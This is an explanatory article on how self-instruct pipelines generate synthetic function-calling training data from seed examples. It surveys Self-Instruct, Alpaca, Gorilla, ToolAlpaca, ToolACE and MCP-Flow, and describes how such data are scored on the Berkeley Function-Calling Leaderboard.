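# Self-Instruct Synthetic Data for Function Calling and the Role of Seed Examples

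## What is function-calling training data, and why is it generated by models?

Function calling, or tool use, lets a language model act through other software. The model answers a request by naming a function and filling in its arguments in a fixed format, and a separate program runs the function. A language model on its own produces only text and has no access to tomorrow's forecast or a hotel's free rooms, but it can write a structured instruction that a weather service or booking system accepts.

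Developers teach models to call functions largely by training them on examples, many of which are now written by language models. In a self-instruct pipeline, developers show a language model a few example tasks, called seed examples, have it write many more, filter the output and train on what remains. The name comes from Self-Instruct, a method for general instructions that Yizhong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. How much the seed examples matter depends on what a function-calling example contains and how a model learns from it.

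### A worked example

A travel assistant might have access to a weather service. Its developer gives the model a tool specification, a machine-readable description of the function's name, purpose, and parameters with their types. Most specifications use JSON, a text format that stores data as pairs of names and values.

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city.",
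  "parameters": {
    "city": {"type": "string", "required": true},
    "day":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["today", "tomorrow"], "required": true},
    "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"], "required": false}
  }
}
```

Here "string" means text, and "enum" lists the only values that the function accepts. Suppose a user asks whether they will need an umbrella in Paris tomorrow. The correct output of the model is this call:

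```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris", "day": "tomorrow"}}
```

"Paris" and "tomorrow" are the arguments, the values that go into the function's parameters. The call omits the unit, which is optional and which the user did not mention. The model itself runs nothing. A surrounding program, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness, reads the call, contacts the weather service and receives a result:

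```json
{"condition": "rain", "chance_of_rain": 0.8, "high": 11}
```

The harness adds this result to the model's input, and the model replies that rain is likely in Paris tomorrow, with a high of 11 degrees, so the user should take an umbrella.

A small error in a function call can make it fail or return the wrong result. If the model writes "town" where the specification has "city", the function cannot run. If it writes "London" when the user asked about Paris, the function runs but returns the wrong forecast. A program can catch the misnamed parameter by comparing the call with the specification, but London is a valid city, so a person or another model has to read the request to catch that error. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, which presents a test of function calling from speech, gives the example of an employer's tax number with one wrong digit. A human reader would consider the transcript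 nearly correct, but the call fails.

### What a training example contains

A training example contains at least the specifications of the available tools, a user request and the correct call. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) store the request in a "query" field and the call in an "answer" field in their data-generation pipeline, *APIGen*. They usually also ask for a "thought", which is reasoning that raises the share of usable outputs. Examples for longer conversations also contain the call's result, the assistant's reply and the user's next request.

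The examples differ in how many tools are available and how many calls the request needs. The travel assistant can illustrate the main types if it also has functions for finding and booking flights.

| Type | Tools on offer | Request | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | get_weather | Do I need an umbrella in Paris tomorrow? | One call to get_weather |
| Choice among tools | get_weather, search_flights, book_flight | Which flights go from Rome to Paris tomorrow? | One call to search_flights |
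| Parallel calls | get_weather | Is it warmer in Paris or in Rome today? | Two calls to get_weather, one per city |
| Sequential calls | search_flights, book_flight | Book the cheapest flight from Rome to Paris tomorrow. | search_flights, then book_flight with the flight number from the result |
| No call | get_weather | Reserve a table for two in Paris tonight. | No call, and a reply that no available tool can do this |

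Liu and colleagues name the single call "simple" and the choice among tools "multiple", and they add a mixed type, "parallel multiple", with several tools and several calls. Parallel and sequential calls pose different problems for anyone producing data. The model can write both weather calls at once, but it can't write the booking call until it has a flight number. A sequential example therefore needs an intermediate result, which someone has to obtain or invent.

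Requests that need no function call are easy to leave out of a dataset. If every request in the training set ends in a call, the model sees no examples of when not to make one. The vendor OculusMind.AI reports that training its small model *OculusMind-ToolCall-8B-v1* specifically for tool calling substantially improved single-turn calls but made the model less likely to decline a call than before. That decline in restraint is the kind of result one would expect from training data with this gap.

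### Fine-tuning, prompting and seeds

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For function calling, the input x is the tool specifications and the request, and the desired output y is the call. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so as to reduce the loss

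L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the desired call. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to "get_weather", then to "city", then to "Paris". Nothing in the formula depends on whether the call works or answers the request. If the example wrongly contains "London", the same procedure makes "London" more probable, which is why errors in generated data are a serious matter.

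In few-shot prompting, the developer puts a few finished examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and adds a new task after them. This does not change the model's weights. The model tends to continue the pattern, so after three requests with JSON calls, it will usually answer a fourth with a JSON call in the same style. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

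A seed example is an example, usually written or checked by people, that developers supply at the start of a pipeline to show the generator, the language model that produces new examples, what to write. Given the Paris request and its call as a seed, along with the specification of a currency converter, a generator might write a request to change 50 dollars into yen and the matching call. Liu and colleagues use seeds this way, sampling a fresh set for each prompt as few-shot references. Seeds guide the generator through prompting. Developers then fine-tune a model, called the student, on the generated examples, so the seeds affect the student mostly through those examples.

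### Why real examples are scarce

Records of people using assistants are a limited source of training data because they contain requests but do not show which function call would have been correct. Someone has to add the correct call by reading the specifications, choosing the function, and writing each argument in exactly the form the function accepts. This is slow and expensive because it requires people who can read technical documentation. The records are also private. They contain names, addresses, booking references and account numbers, and a company that deletes these before sharing its logs also deletes much of what the model was supposed to learn to copy into the call. New tools have no usage logs yet.

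Tools also change or disappear, which makes examples that use them outdated. Liu and colleagues started with 16,464 web functions in ToolBench, an earlier collection from a commercial marketplace. They removed functions with unusable documentation or no parameters, then sent test requests to the endpoints and discarded those that timed out or returned errors. That left 3,539 functions, a little over a fifth. This fraction gives an idea of how much of a large public collection was usable, but it does not measure how quickly tools stop working, because functions were removed for several reasons.

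Published training data had other gaps. Liu and colleagues found hardly any public examples of parallel calls, and they noted that NexusRaven and Gorilla OpenFunctions-v2, two strong open models for function calling, had been released without their training data. Training data need to be broad because tools vary so much. In Liu and colleagues' example, a model that has mostly seen restaurant bookings may struggle when a user asks for stock prices.

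Generated data get around several of these obstacles. A model can write requests for a new function as soon as its specification exists, and the requests need not contain any customer's details. Developers can generate more of whatever kind of example is missing, such as parallel calls. Unlike ordinary chat, a function call can also be tested by running it, and Liu and colleagues based their design on this advantage. They released about 60,000 examples and drew on a library of 3,673 functions, the 3,539 from the web plus 134 written in Python. However, generated requests are not evidence that anyone would ask for these things, or ask in these words.

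### Measuring the result: the Berkeley leaderboard

Researchers usually test whether such data help by training a student model on them and evaluating it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, explain that no standard test existed before theirs, partly because it is hard to collect diverse real functions and to decide when a call is valid. Their test covers all the types in the table above, in several programming languages, including requests that no available function can satisfy.

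For single-turn requests, BFCL parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function at the top and its arguments beneath, and compares it with a reference answer. For the umbrella request, the checker looks for the name "get_weather", then for each parameter and a value of the right type that the reference accepts. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) contrasts this with plain text matching, which would fail a call for a harmless difference in formatting. Under the tree comparison, a call that gives the day before the city still passes. According to the rules as restated in *UniACE* (2026), a call fails if it includes an argument absent from the reference, but parallel calls can appear in any order.

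The checker does not have to run the tools, so the benchmark can extend to thousands of functions, as Patil and colleagues point out. It is also deterministic, which is why *Notation Matters* (2026) prefers it to a language-model judge, which costs more and varies from run to run.

Multi-turn conversations need a different approach because different sequences of calls can reach the same goal. For these, BFCL does run the calls, using a simulated system. According to *LoopTool* (2025), the evaluator compares the system's state at the end of each turn with the expected state. In the travel example, it would check whether the right seat is booked. The third version of the benchmark had 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn cases.

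BFCL's scoring is also sometimes wrong. BFCL stores each reference value inside a list of acceptable alternatives, and *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that this fails when the correct argument is a list of lists. In one case, the checker rejected an argument that was byte-for-byte identical to the reference because it treated the outer list as a set of alternatives. In *Forethought* (2026), three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing failed cases from the multi-turn part and found a recurring class of outputs that worked but received no credit. This review is weaker evidence than the list bug, which anyone can reproduce, because *Forethought* gives no counts per system and does not claim that the annotators were independent. Still, a difference of a point or two between models on BFCL should not carry much weight.

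The current version of BFCL in late 2026 is V4, which the Gorilla project at Berkeley announced in July 2025. The first version introduced the syntax-tree comparison, the second added functions and requests from outside contributors, and the third added multi-turn tasks. V4 adds web search, a memory store, and a test of how much the format of its instructions affects a model's performance. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* announcement in May 2026 reported a score of 75.0 for Qwen3.7-Max. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from November, lists six V4 results between 66.8 and 80.6. So the best models still fail a substantial share of the test, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* page lists the benchmark as not saturated.

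Higher reported scores cover less of the benchmark. Bad Theory Labs' *BTL-3*, a model with 27 billion parameters, scores 88.5% on the syntax-tree part of V4 alone. For Bad Theory Labs' *BTL-4*, which scores 73.5%, that part comprises 1,240 cases and includes none of the search or memory tasks. Lower scores can also mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) uses a 500-task version, on which the model Muse Spark Open scores 59.1% when the testers host it themselves. With no change in its training, the same model scores 49.9% and 50.7% through two commercial hosts, because those hosts return text arguments such as booking references as numbers.

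When Liu and colleagues tested their student models in 2024, BFCL had about 2,000 cases and no multi-turn tasks, so scores from that period are not comparable to V4 scores.

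## How does the original Self-Instruct method turn 175 seeds into 52,000 instructions?

The original Self-Instruct method teaches a model to follow general instructions, such as writing an email, sorting a list or labeling a review as positive or negative, rather than to call tools. In 2022 developers usually did this by fine-tuning models on human-written instructions. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) considered such data expensive and narrow, because people tend to write tasks that are already popular in language research. They started from 175 human-written tasks and generated the rest with GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020 that was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

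In Self-Instruct, a task consists of an instruction and one or more instances, each an input with its output. For the instruction "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input is a list and the output is the same list in ascending order. Some instructions, such as a request for exercises to do at home, need no input.

### The generation loop

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
pool = 175 human-written tasks
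repeat until the pool is large enough:
    draw 6 human-written and 2 generated instructions from the pool
    have the model continue the list with new instructions
    for each new instruction:
        have the model decide whether it is a classification task
        if yes: write the possible outputs first, then an input for each
        if no:  write an input first, then its output
        apply the filters
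        add what survives to the pool
fine-tune the same model on the generated tasks
```

The authors and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the seeds without consulting existing datasets. Each seed has one instruction and one instance. Twenty-five of the 175 seeds are classification tasks, which have a small, fixed set of possible answers. Wang and colleagues expected, for example, that a coding task in the prompt would make the model more likely to propose other coding tasks, and that a coding answer would show it how to solve them. They concluded that more diverse seeds lead to more diverse and better data, but they did not test this by changing the seeds.

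The first prompt in each round is a request for "a series of tasks", followed by eight instructions listed as Tasks 1 to 8 and then "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, and the program cuts it off at Task 16, so one prompt yields at most seven new instructions. Wang and colleagues included two generated instructions among the eight to promote diversity. The fixed ratio also limits drift, because the other six are human-written even when generated instructions far outnumber human-written ones in the pool.

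This prompt contains only instructions, so GPT-3 writes the inputs and outputs separately. It first labels the new instruction as a classification task or not, using a prompt with 12 classification instructions and 19 non-classification instructions from the seed set. For non-classification tasks, the next prompt gives GPT-3 several complete seed tasks, and GPT-3 writes an input for the new instruction, followed by the output.

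That order produced classification data skewed toward some labels. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences, so the error label would rarely have appeared. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for these tasks. If the task is to judge whether a customer is satisfied, GPT-3 first writes the label "Satisfied" and a matching dialogue, then the label "Unsatisfied" and another dialogue.

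### The similarity filter

A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have m and n words, LCS/m is the shared fraction of one and LCS/n the shared fraction of the other. The study notes *self instruct* define ROUGE-L as the F1 score of these two fractions, their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

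F = 2 × LCS / (m + n).

The score runs from 0, for texts with no word in common, to 1, for identical texts.

Suppose the pool already contains "What is the weather in Paris today", and GPT-3 generates the same sentence with Tokyo in place of Paris. Both sentences have seven words and share six of them in order, so F = 12/14 = 0.86 and the filter rejects the new one. If GPT-3 instead generates "Tell me if it will rain in Paris", which has eight words, the two sentences share only "in Paris", so F = 4/15 = 0.27 and the filter keeps the new one.

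For an assistant with a weather function, this is nearly backwards, because the rain question needs almost the same call as the original, while the Tokyo question needs a different argument. Rejecting the Tokyo question makes more sense for general instructions. In Wang and colleagues' format, Paris and Tokyo could be two inputs to a single instruction about the weather in a given city, and the similarity filter compares only instructions. The filter measures wording, not meaning, which is one reason later work uses other measures of diversity.

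The remaining filters are simple rules. The program drops instructions that are too long or too short, and those that contain words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because these words usually refer to things a text model cannot process. It also removes duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that repeat the input. None of these rules tests whether an answer is correct.

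### Yield and quality

The process yielded 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed, with 82,439 instances. Of these instructions, 11,584 were classification tasks. The average instruction had about 16 words and the average output about 19. Generating the data cost around $600 in OpenAI fees.

To check quality, one of the authors reviewed 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance of each.

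| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at carrying them out. If the sample is representative, about 38,000 of the 82,439 instances have at least one fault. This estimate is rough because a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the only reviewer had helped design the method.

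Some of the faults are severe. In one example, the task is to find the person with the highest salary among several candidates, and the output is "Highest salary". In another, the output for the question "What is your salary?" is a fragment of Python code. Other faults are milder, as when an instruction asked for an author's attitude toward part-time work and GPT-3 supplied no text as input, but wrote a passage in the output and then correctly described the author's attitude.

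### Results of training on the data

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data it had generated. They tested it on 119 tasks, with 100 instances each, from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. They again used ROUGE-L, this time to compare the model's answer with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
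| GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on data from T0, an earlier human-made collection | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

InstructGPT was OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, trained with human annotations and private user data. Self-Instruct came within a point of it for about $600 in generation costs and $338 in fine-tuning, which was a striking result in 2022.

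Much of the 33-point gain comes from the low starting point. Untuned GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, which ROUGE-L penalizes heavily. If the reference answer is one word and a model gives that word followed by 39 others, its F-score is 2/41, or about 5 on the 100-point scale. A model can therefore improve its score greatly by learning to answer briefly and stop. Current models already do this, so the size of the gain doesn't indicate how much similar data would help today.

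A second test used 252 new instructions closer to everyday use, such as writing emails and programs. People who had written the instructions graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. When answers with minor flaws were counted as acceptable, the fine-tuned GPT-3 was 5% behind the same version of InstructGPT and well ahead of the GPT-3 models trained on the two human-made collections.

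Wang and colleagues also used this test to compare the effects of quantity and quality. They trained GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes, starting with the 175 seeds alone. Performance rose with subset size but nearly leveled off after 16,000 instructions, so the remaining 36,000 or so added little. On Super-NaturalInstructions, it leveled off at a few hundred instructions.

To test quality, Self-Instruct kept every instruction and input but had text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, rewrite the outputs. GPT-3 trained on this version did 10% better. Since only the outputs had changed, this suggests that GPT-3's answers were a major weakness of the data, in line with the 58% from the review. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from more correct answers and how much from better writing, because the stronger model probably improved both.

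### Why faulty data still helped

Many of the faulty examples still showed how to answer in the form an instruction calls for, an ability untuned GPT-3 lacked. Wang and colleagues observed that most had the correct format or were partly correct. An example that names the wrong capital of a country still shows that the question calls for only a short place name. Training reinforces features that nearly all examples share, while errors that differ from one example to the next have no consistent effect. But if the generator makes the same mistake every time, the student will tend to learn it.

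Experiments in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) support the idea that much of the early gain came from format. One experiment reduced the task descriptions used in training to the list of possible answers, or removed them entirely for open-ended tasks. Another deliberately used wrong worked examples for each task. Models trained in these ways could still improve from 22 to 46 on ROUGE-L. With up to 50 training instances per task, wrong worked examples did almost as well as correct ones, and with 200 the correct ones were slightly ahead. The experiments show that models can gain a lot while making little use of their instructions. They do not show that wrong outputs are harmless, because the wrong answers were in the prompts, not in the outputs that the models learned to produce.

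The student also picks up content from its training examples. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) traces false statements by a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to particular training examples, from which the model had copied words or facts that did not fit the new question. Tolerating partly correct outputs is also less useful for function calling, because one wrong argument can make the whole call wrong.

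### Fifteen seeds instead of 175

In the same month, *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) described a similar pipeline that needed only 15 seeds, taken from the training part of Super-NaturalInstructions and divided into five sets of three. Each prompt showed one set and asked for a fourth example. The pipeline never added generated examples to its prompts, so all the variety had to come from random sampling, with settings that allowed unlikely words. A separate step generated the outputs, always choosing the most probable next token to favor accuracy.

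The result was 68,478 examples, or more than 4,500 per seed. Automatic rephrasing of the instructions brought the total to 240,670. In a manual check of 200 examples from the smaller set, 56.5% were correct, close to the 54% for Self-Instruct. Those 200 examples covered 117 distinct tasks.

Honovich and colleagues trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on 64,000 of the examples. It scored 51.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions, compared with 54.0 after training on the same number of human-made examples from that collection. On LMentry, a test of elementary language abilities, it scored higher when trained on the generated data, 42.0 against 34.6. So a pipeline can work with very few seeds, at least for general instructions and with a capable generator.

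Having few seeds makes each one more influential. When Honovich and colleagues generated 2,000 training examples from each of five seed sets, four sets led to scores between 46.0 and 46.9, and the fifth led to 41.9. In the weak set, only one of the three seeds specified which answers were allowed. The generated examples followed this pattern, and 1,376 of the 2,000 had no such restriction, compared with 28 to 880 for the other sets.

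Another of their experiments seems to conflict with Self-Instruct, in which Wang and colleagues used plain GPT-3 for everything. Their own generator was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that could already follow instructions. When they used plain GPT-3 to write the instructions and inputs, the student's score fell only from 48.7 to 44.2. When plain GPT-3 also wrote the outputs, the score fell to 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then kept generating unnecessary text.

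The prompts probably explain the difference. Honovich and colleagues gave the generator an instruction and an input, followed by the word "Output:", with no finished answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-3 complete seed tasks, including their outputs, and cut off its text when it began another task. If so, the seeds in Self-Instruct suggested topics and also gave GPT-3, which could not yet follow instructions, examples of finished answers. A generator that already follows instructions has less need for such examples.

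### Self-generation and distillation

The "self" in Self-Instruct means that the model that generates the training data is also the one trained on it. Wang and colleagues compare the method to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model, except that here a model's knowledge is "distilled to itself". Apart from the seeds and the filters, the fine-tuned GPT-3 learned only from what the original GPT-3 could already produce. The exception is the experiment with rewritten outputs, which Wang and colleagues describe as distillation.

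Others soon adapted the procedure so that one model generated the data and a different model was trained on it. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 seeds but used text-davinci-003 to generate the examples and trained Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on them. It simplified the pipeline and produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. In a blind comparison on Wang and colleagues' everyday instructions, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The judges were five of Alpaca's authors, who acknowledged that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity.

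| Source | Seeds | Generator | Student | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 175 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Honovich and colleagues | 15 | text-davinci-002 | T5 11B | No |
| Taori and colleagues | 175 | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B | No |

Alpaca's arrangement became the usual one, and *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) reports that most self-instruct frameworks rely heavily on powerful closed models. Some surveys wrongly attribute this practice to the original method. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes Self-Instruct as learning from data generated by state-of-the-art models and names GPT-4 as a possible generator, although GPT-4 did not come out until 2023. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) correctly names GPT-3 but reports the 33-point gain as a lead over models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions. The gain was over untuned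 GPT-3, and the model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions was almost ten points ahead of Self-Instruct. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method accurately, but its own definition of self-improvement allows for teacher models, so the word "self" in recent work does not show whether a pipeline uses one.

What a result shows depends on whether the model generates its own training data or learns from a stronger generator. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) points out that when a model teaches itself, teacher and student often share the same errors, so the data are unlikely to correct them. A stronger generator can supply answers that the student could not have written. But the student may then improve more because of the generator's ability than because of the seeds or filters, and only an experiment that keeps the generator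 fixed can separate these effects. The student also picks up the generator's habits. Alpaca's answers, like those of its generator, text-davinci-003, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. The generator's terms of use can also limit what is done with the student. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its model to develop competitors.

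Most of the limitations that Wang and colleagues list come from relying on what GPT-3 already knew. They expected most of the gains to be on tasks that are common in GPT-3's training text, with weaker results on unusual instructions. They suspected that the method works best with large models, but did not test smaller ones. They also worried that the loop could amplify social biases, and cited the difficulty of getting balanced labels as a sign of GPT-3's existing biases.

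Researchers still train models on data the models generate themselves, alongside distillation from other models, but newer methods add steps that Self-Instruct lacked. In Self-Instruct, only the pool changes from round to round, and GPT-3's weights stay the same until the final fine-tuning. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model trains after every round, and a version of it with a running average of its weights generates and checks the data for the next. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, self-improvement is most powerful when the outputs are easy to verify. Wang and colleagues had no easy way to verify emails and essays, but a program can check a function call by running it.

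## How is the method adapted to tools and function calls?

Unlike a general instruction such as "Sort the given list ascendingly", which makes sense on its own, a request for a function call has a correct answer only in relation to the available tools. A pipeline for function calling therefore needs tools before it can generate anything else. Developers either collect tool specifications or have the generator invent them, and the generator then writes matching requests and calls.

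The simplest seed is a request paired with its function call. For longer conversations, the seed can be a whole dialogue with tool results and follow-up questions, and when the generator has to invent tools, it can be a tool specification. Most prompts also include specifications to set the subject of the new request. For example, the specification of get_weather is included so that the generator writes a request about the weather, not a similar specification. Papers do not always distinguish between these two uses of a specification. *TOOLFLOW* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the 16,000 ready-made tools it starts from "seed data".

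### Gorilla: 18 seeds for 1,645 functions

In May 2023, Shishir Patil and three colleagues released Gorilla, which applied the self-instruct approach to function calls. Gorilla's functions load machine-learning models from the public collections Hugging Face (925 models), TensorFlow Hub (626) and Torch Hub (94). A typical call is a line of Python that loads a model for finding objects in photographs. The team turned each model's documentation into a JSON record with the call, its arguments, a description and any known performance figures.

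The seed set has only 18 handwritten pairs of a request and a call, six for each collection. For each function, GPT-4 received the documentation and three of the six pairs, and wrote ten requests. Six pairs allow only 20 sets of three, so nearly all the variety had to come from the documentation. Ten requests for each of 1,645 functions make 16,450 in total. That is about 900 per seed, compared with about 300 in Self-Instruct, and the ratio is about 1,500 for Hugging Face alone. The paper also gives the size of the released dataset as "over 11,000" pairs, which would mean about 600 per seed.

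The documentation already contained the calls, so GPT-4 only had to describe a user who might need the function. In one example, the user is a zoo that wants to detect the movement of different animals, and the correct call loads an object-detection model from TensorFlow Hub.

The team instructed GPT-4 not to name the function or hint at it in the request. If a request named the function, the student could copy the name without learning what the function is for, and real users rarely know such names. But a request without a name may fit several functions. The team counted more than 40 models that can classify an image, yet each training pair presents only one as the answer.

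Gorilla is a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on this data. It was tested on held-out generated pairs, 10% of those for Hugging Face and 20% for the other two collections. On TensorFlow Hub, Gorilla gave the correct call for 84% of requests without seeing any documentation, compared with 18% for GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-3.5. But with ten requests per function, a random split puts almost every function in both the training and the test data, so Gorilla had probably seen the correct calls in training, while the other models had to recall exact names from their general training. When every model received the right documentation, GPT-3.5 scored 95% and a version of Gorilla trained with documentation scored 94%. The test shows that a small model can learn a catalog and match requests in GPT-4's style to it, but not how well it would handle new functions or requests written by people.

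### Where the tools come from

Gorilla's calls have little to fill in because each one loads a fixed model, whereas a call to get_weather needs a city and a day from the request. Student models also benefit from seeing many different tools. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) raised the number of tools from 10 to 400 while keeping the number of training examples constant. The student's accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 51% to 70%. Developers have found large collections of tools in quite different places.

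One source of functions is a marketplace of working services. *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolBench, the collection from which APIGen later took most of its functions. According to *Exploring Autonomous Agents through the Lens of Large Language Models* (2024), the builders gathered web functions in 49 categories, had ChatGPT write requests that use them, and then had ChatGPT search for a chain of calls that fulfills each request. The search is depth-first, meaning it follows one chain as far as it goes before backing up to try another. The process produced over 126,000 examples.

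However, real functions can make poor training data. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Seal-Tools* that nearly 34% of ToolBench's tools have no required parameters, so a model can call them without extracting any values from the user's request.

Tang and colleagues took only names and one-line introductions from a public list of more than 1,400 web services, and had ChatGPT write the rest of each description. For a service about public holidays, ChatGPT wrote functions that list holidays, search for them and give details. The prompt for these descriptions contained one finished example, for a pet-adoption service. The prompt for user requests gave rules instead of examples. ChatGPT had to write ten requests of one or two sentences, mix questions with commands, name concrete things, try not to repeat verbs, and never mention the service by name. From 500 services, this process produced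 426 usable tools and 3,938 training examples.

None of these services had to work, because another model made up their answers. Training on made-up answers may have left the student model less reliable with real services than with simulated ones. After training, the model, which has 13 billion parameters, handled 70% of requests for new simulated tools and 61% of requests for 11 real services. GPT-3.5 fell only from 75% to 73%. Each test had little more than 100 requests, so chance may explain part of the difference.

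Wu and colleagues went further and had ChatGPT generate the tools themselves. When they asked for tools directly, ChatGPT soon repeated itself, and they estimate that this would have produced only about 100 tools. So they had it list 146 fields, such as science, divide them into 5,860 subfields, and then write tools for one subfield at a time. The process started with one sample field and one sample tool and produced 4,076 tools. One of them, getTemperature, takes a location, a unit and a time of day, much like the travel assistant's weather function. ChatGPT also had to end each parameter's description with sample values, such as Beijing, London and New York for the location, because without them it filled the calls with generic and repetitive values.

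*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) uses a loop like that of Self-Instruct to generate the tools themselves. A model first searches manuals and other technical documents for things that software can do, such as getting a forecast or sending an email, and arranges them in a tree. A generator then writes a new tool specification based on a branch of this tree and a sample specification from a pool. It varies the result by adding parameters, changing their types or tightening the constraints. The final collection, which includes some real tools, has 26,507 tools in 390 domains.

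ToolACE also uses the student model to adjust the difficulty of the data. The pipeline calculates the student's average loss per answer token on each example. If the loss is low, the student has little left to learn from the example, so the pipeline prompts for a more complex request. If the loss is very high, it prompts for a simpler one. The loss tends to rise with the number of tools available, the number of tools needed, and how much the wording of the request differs from that of the specification.

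More recent work can draw on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Programs that offer tools through MCP are called MCP servers. In *MCP-Flow*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a web-browsing agent to collect servers from six marketplaces, then ran the servers and read their specifications. This yielded 1,166 servers and 11,536 tools, although only 356 of the servers returned valid results. *MCP-Flow* leaves out servers that need access keys, which excludes many tools tied to a user's own accounts.

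The team uses seeds much as Gorilla does. For each tool, GPT-4o writes five requests modeled on examples that people selected, then revises them in two rounds. Suppose a request starts as "What's the weather going to be like?" In the first round, slot filling, the model adds a value for every missing required parameter, which might give "What's the weather going to be like in Lyon tomorrow?" In the second, which the team calls evolution, the model makes the request harder or more specific, perhaps "I'm cycling across Lyon tomorrow and can't get my laptop wet. Should I take the tram?" After both rounds, GPT-4o writes the call. A filter also removes requests worded too much like the tool's description, since these make the choice of tool trivial. Gorilla's rule against names serves the same purpose. The final dataset has 68,733 pairs.

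### Request first or call first

Once the generator has a set of tools, it can write a request and then the call that fulfills it, or start with the call and write a request to match.

| Dataset | Source of the tools | Number of tools | Written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Documentation from three model collections | 1,645 | Call |
| ToolBench | Web services on a marketplace | 16,464 | Request |
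| ToolAlpaca | Real names, with documentation by ChatGPT | 426 | Request |
| Seal-Tools | ChatGPT | 4,076 | Call |
| ToolACE | A mixture of real and generated tools | 26,507 | Request |
| MCP-Flow | Live servers | 11,536 | Request |

Tool counts are not fully comparable across datasets. ToolAlpaca's 426 tools have almost five functions each, while ToolBench counts each function as a tool. The ToolACE paper lists 3,938 tools for ToolAlpaca, but that is its number of training examples.

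If the generator writes the request first, it may produce a question that has no correct call. For example, given get_weather, which accepts only "today" and "tomorrow", it might write a realistic question such as "Will it rain in Paris this weekend?" If the model that writes the call then puts "tomorrow", the student model learns from that pair to answer a different question from the one the user asked. A human reviewer judged 12% of the requests unsolvable in a sample of 100 ToolAlpaca examples.

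The generator can write the function call first, such as a call to get_weather with the arguments "Paris" and "tomorrow". A program can check this call against the specification before the generator writes a matching request, such as "Do I need an umbrella in Paris tomorrow?" The program can then check that the request contains both "Paris" and "tomorrow". This order is easier because the generator describes a solution it already has instead of finding one. Self-Instruct also generated outputs before inputs for classification tasks.

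However, the generator may well repeat the call's specification, since that is the easiest way to describe it. It might write "Get the weather forecast for the city of Paris for tomorrow", with no mention of umbrellas. The problem grows with the number of calls. A request such as "Find the flights from Rome to Paris tomorrow, select the cheapest one, and book it using its flight number" gives the student the whole plan, so the student gets no practice in planning. Wu and colleagues accepted this to some extent. They chose a brief style for their requests, and their prompt for examples with several tools requires the request to mention every value that doesn't come from an earlier call.

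Writing the call first doesn't guarantee that the request will match it either. The prompt in Seal-Tools includes a sample in which the calls find an Italian restaurant, check the traffic and order a taxi, but the request asks for a rental car. ChatGPT therefore had a mismatched pair to imitate when it wrote the examples with several tools.

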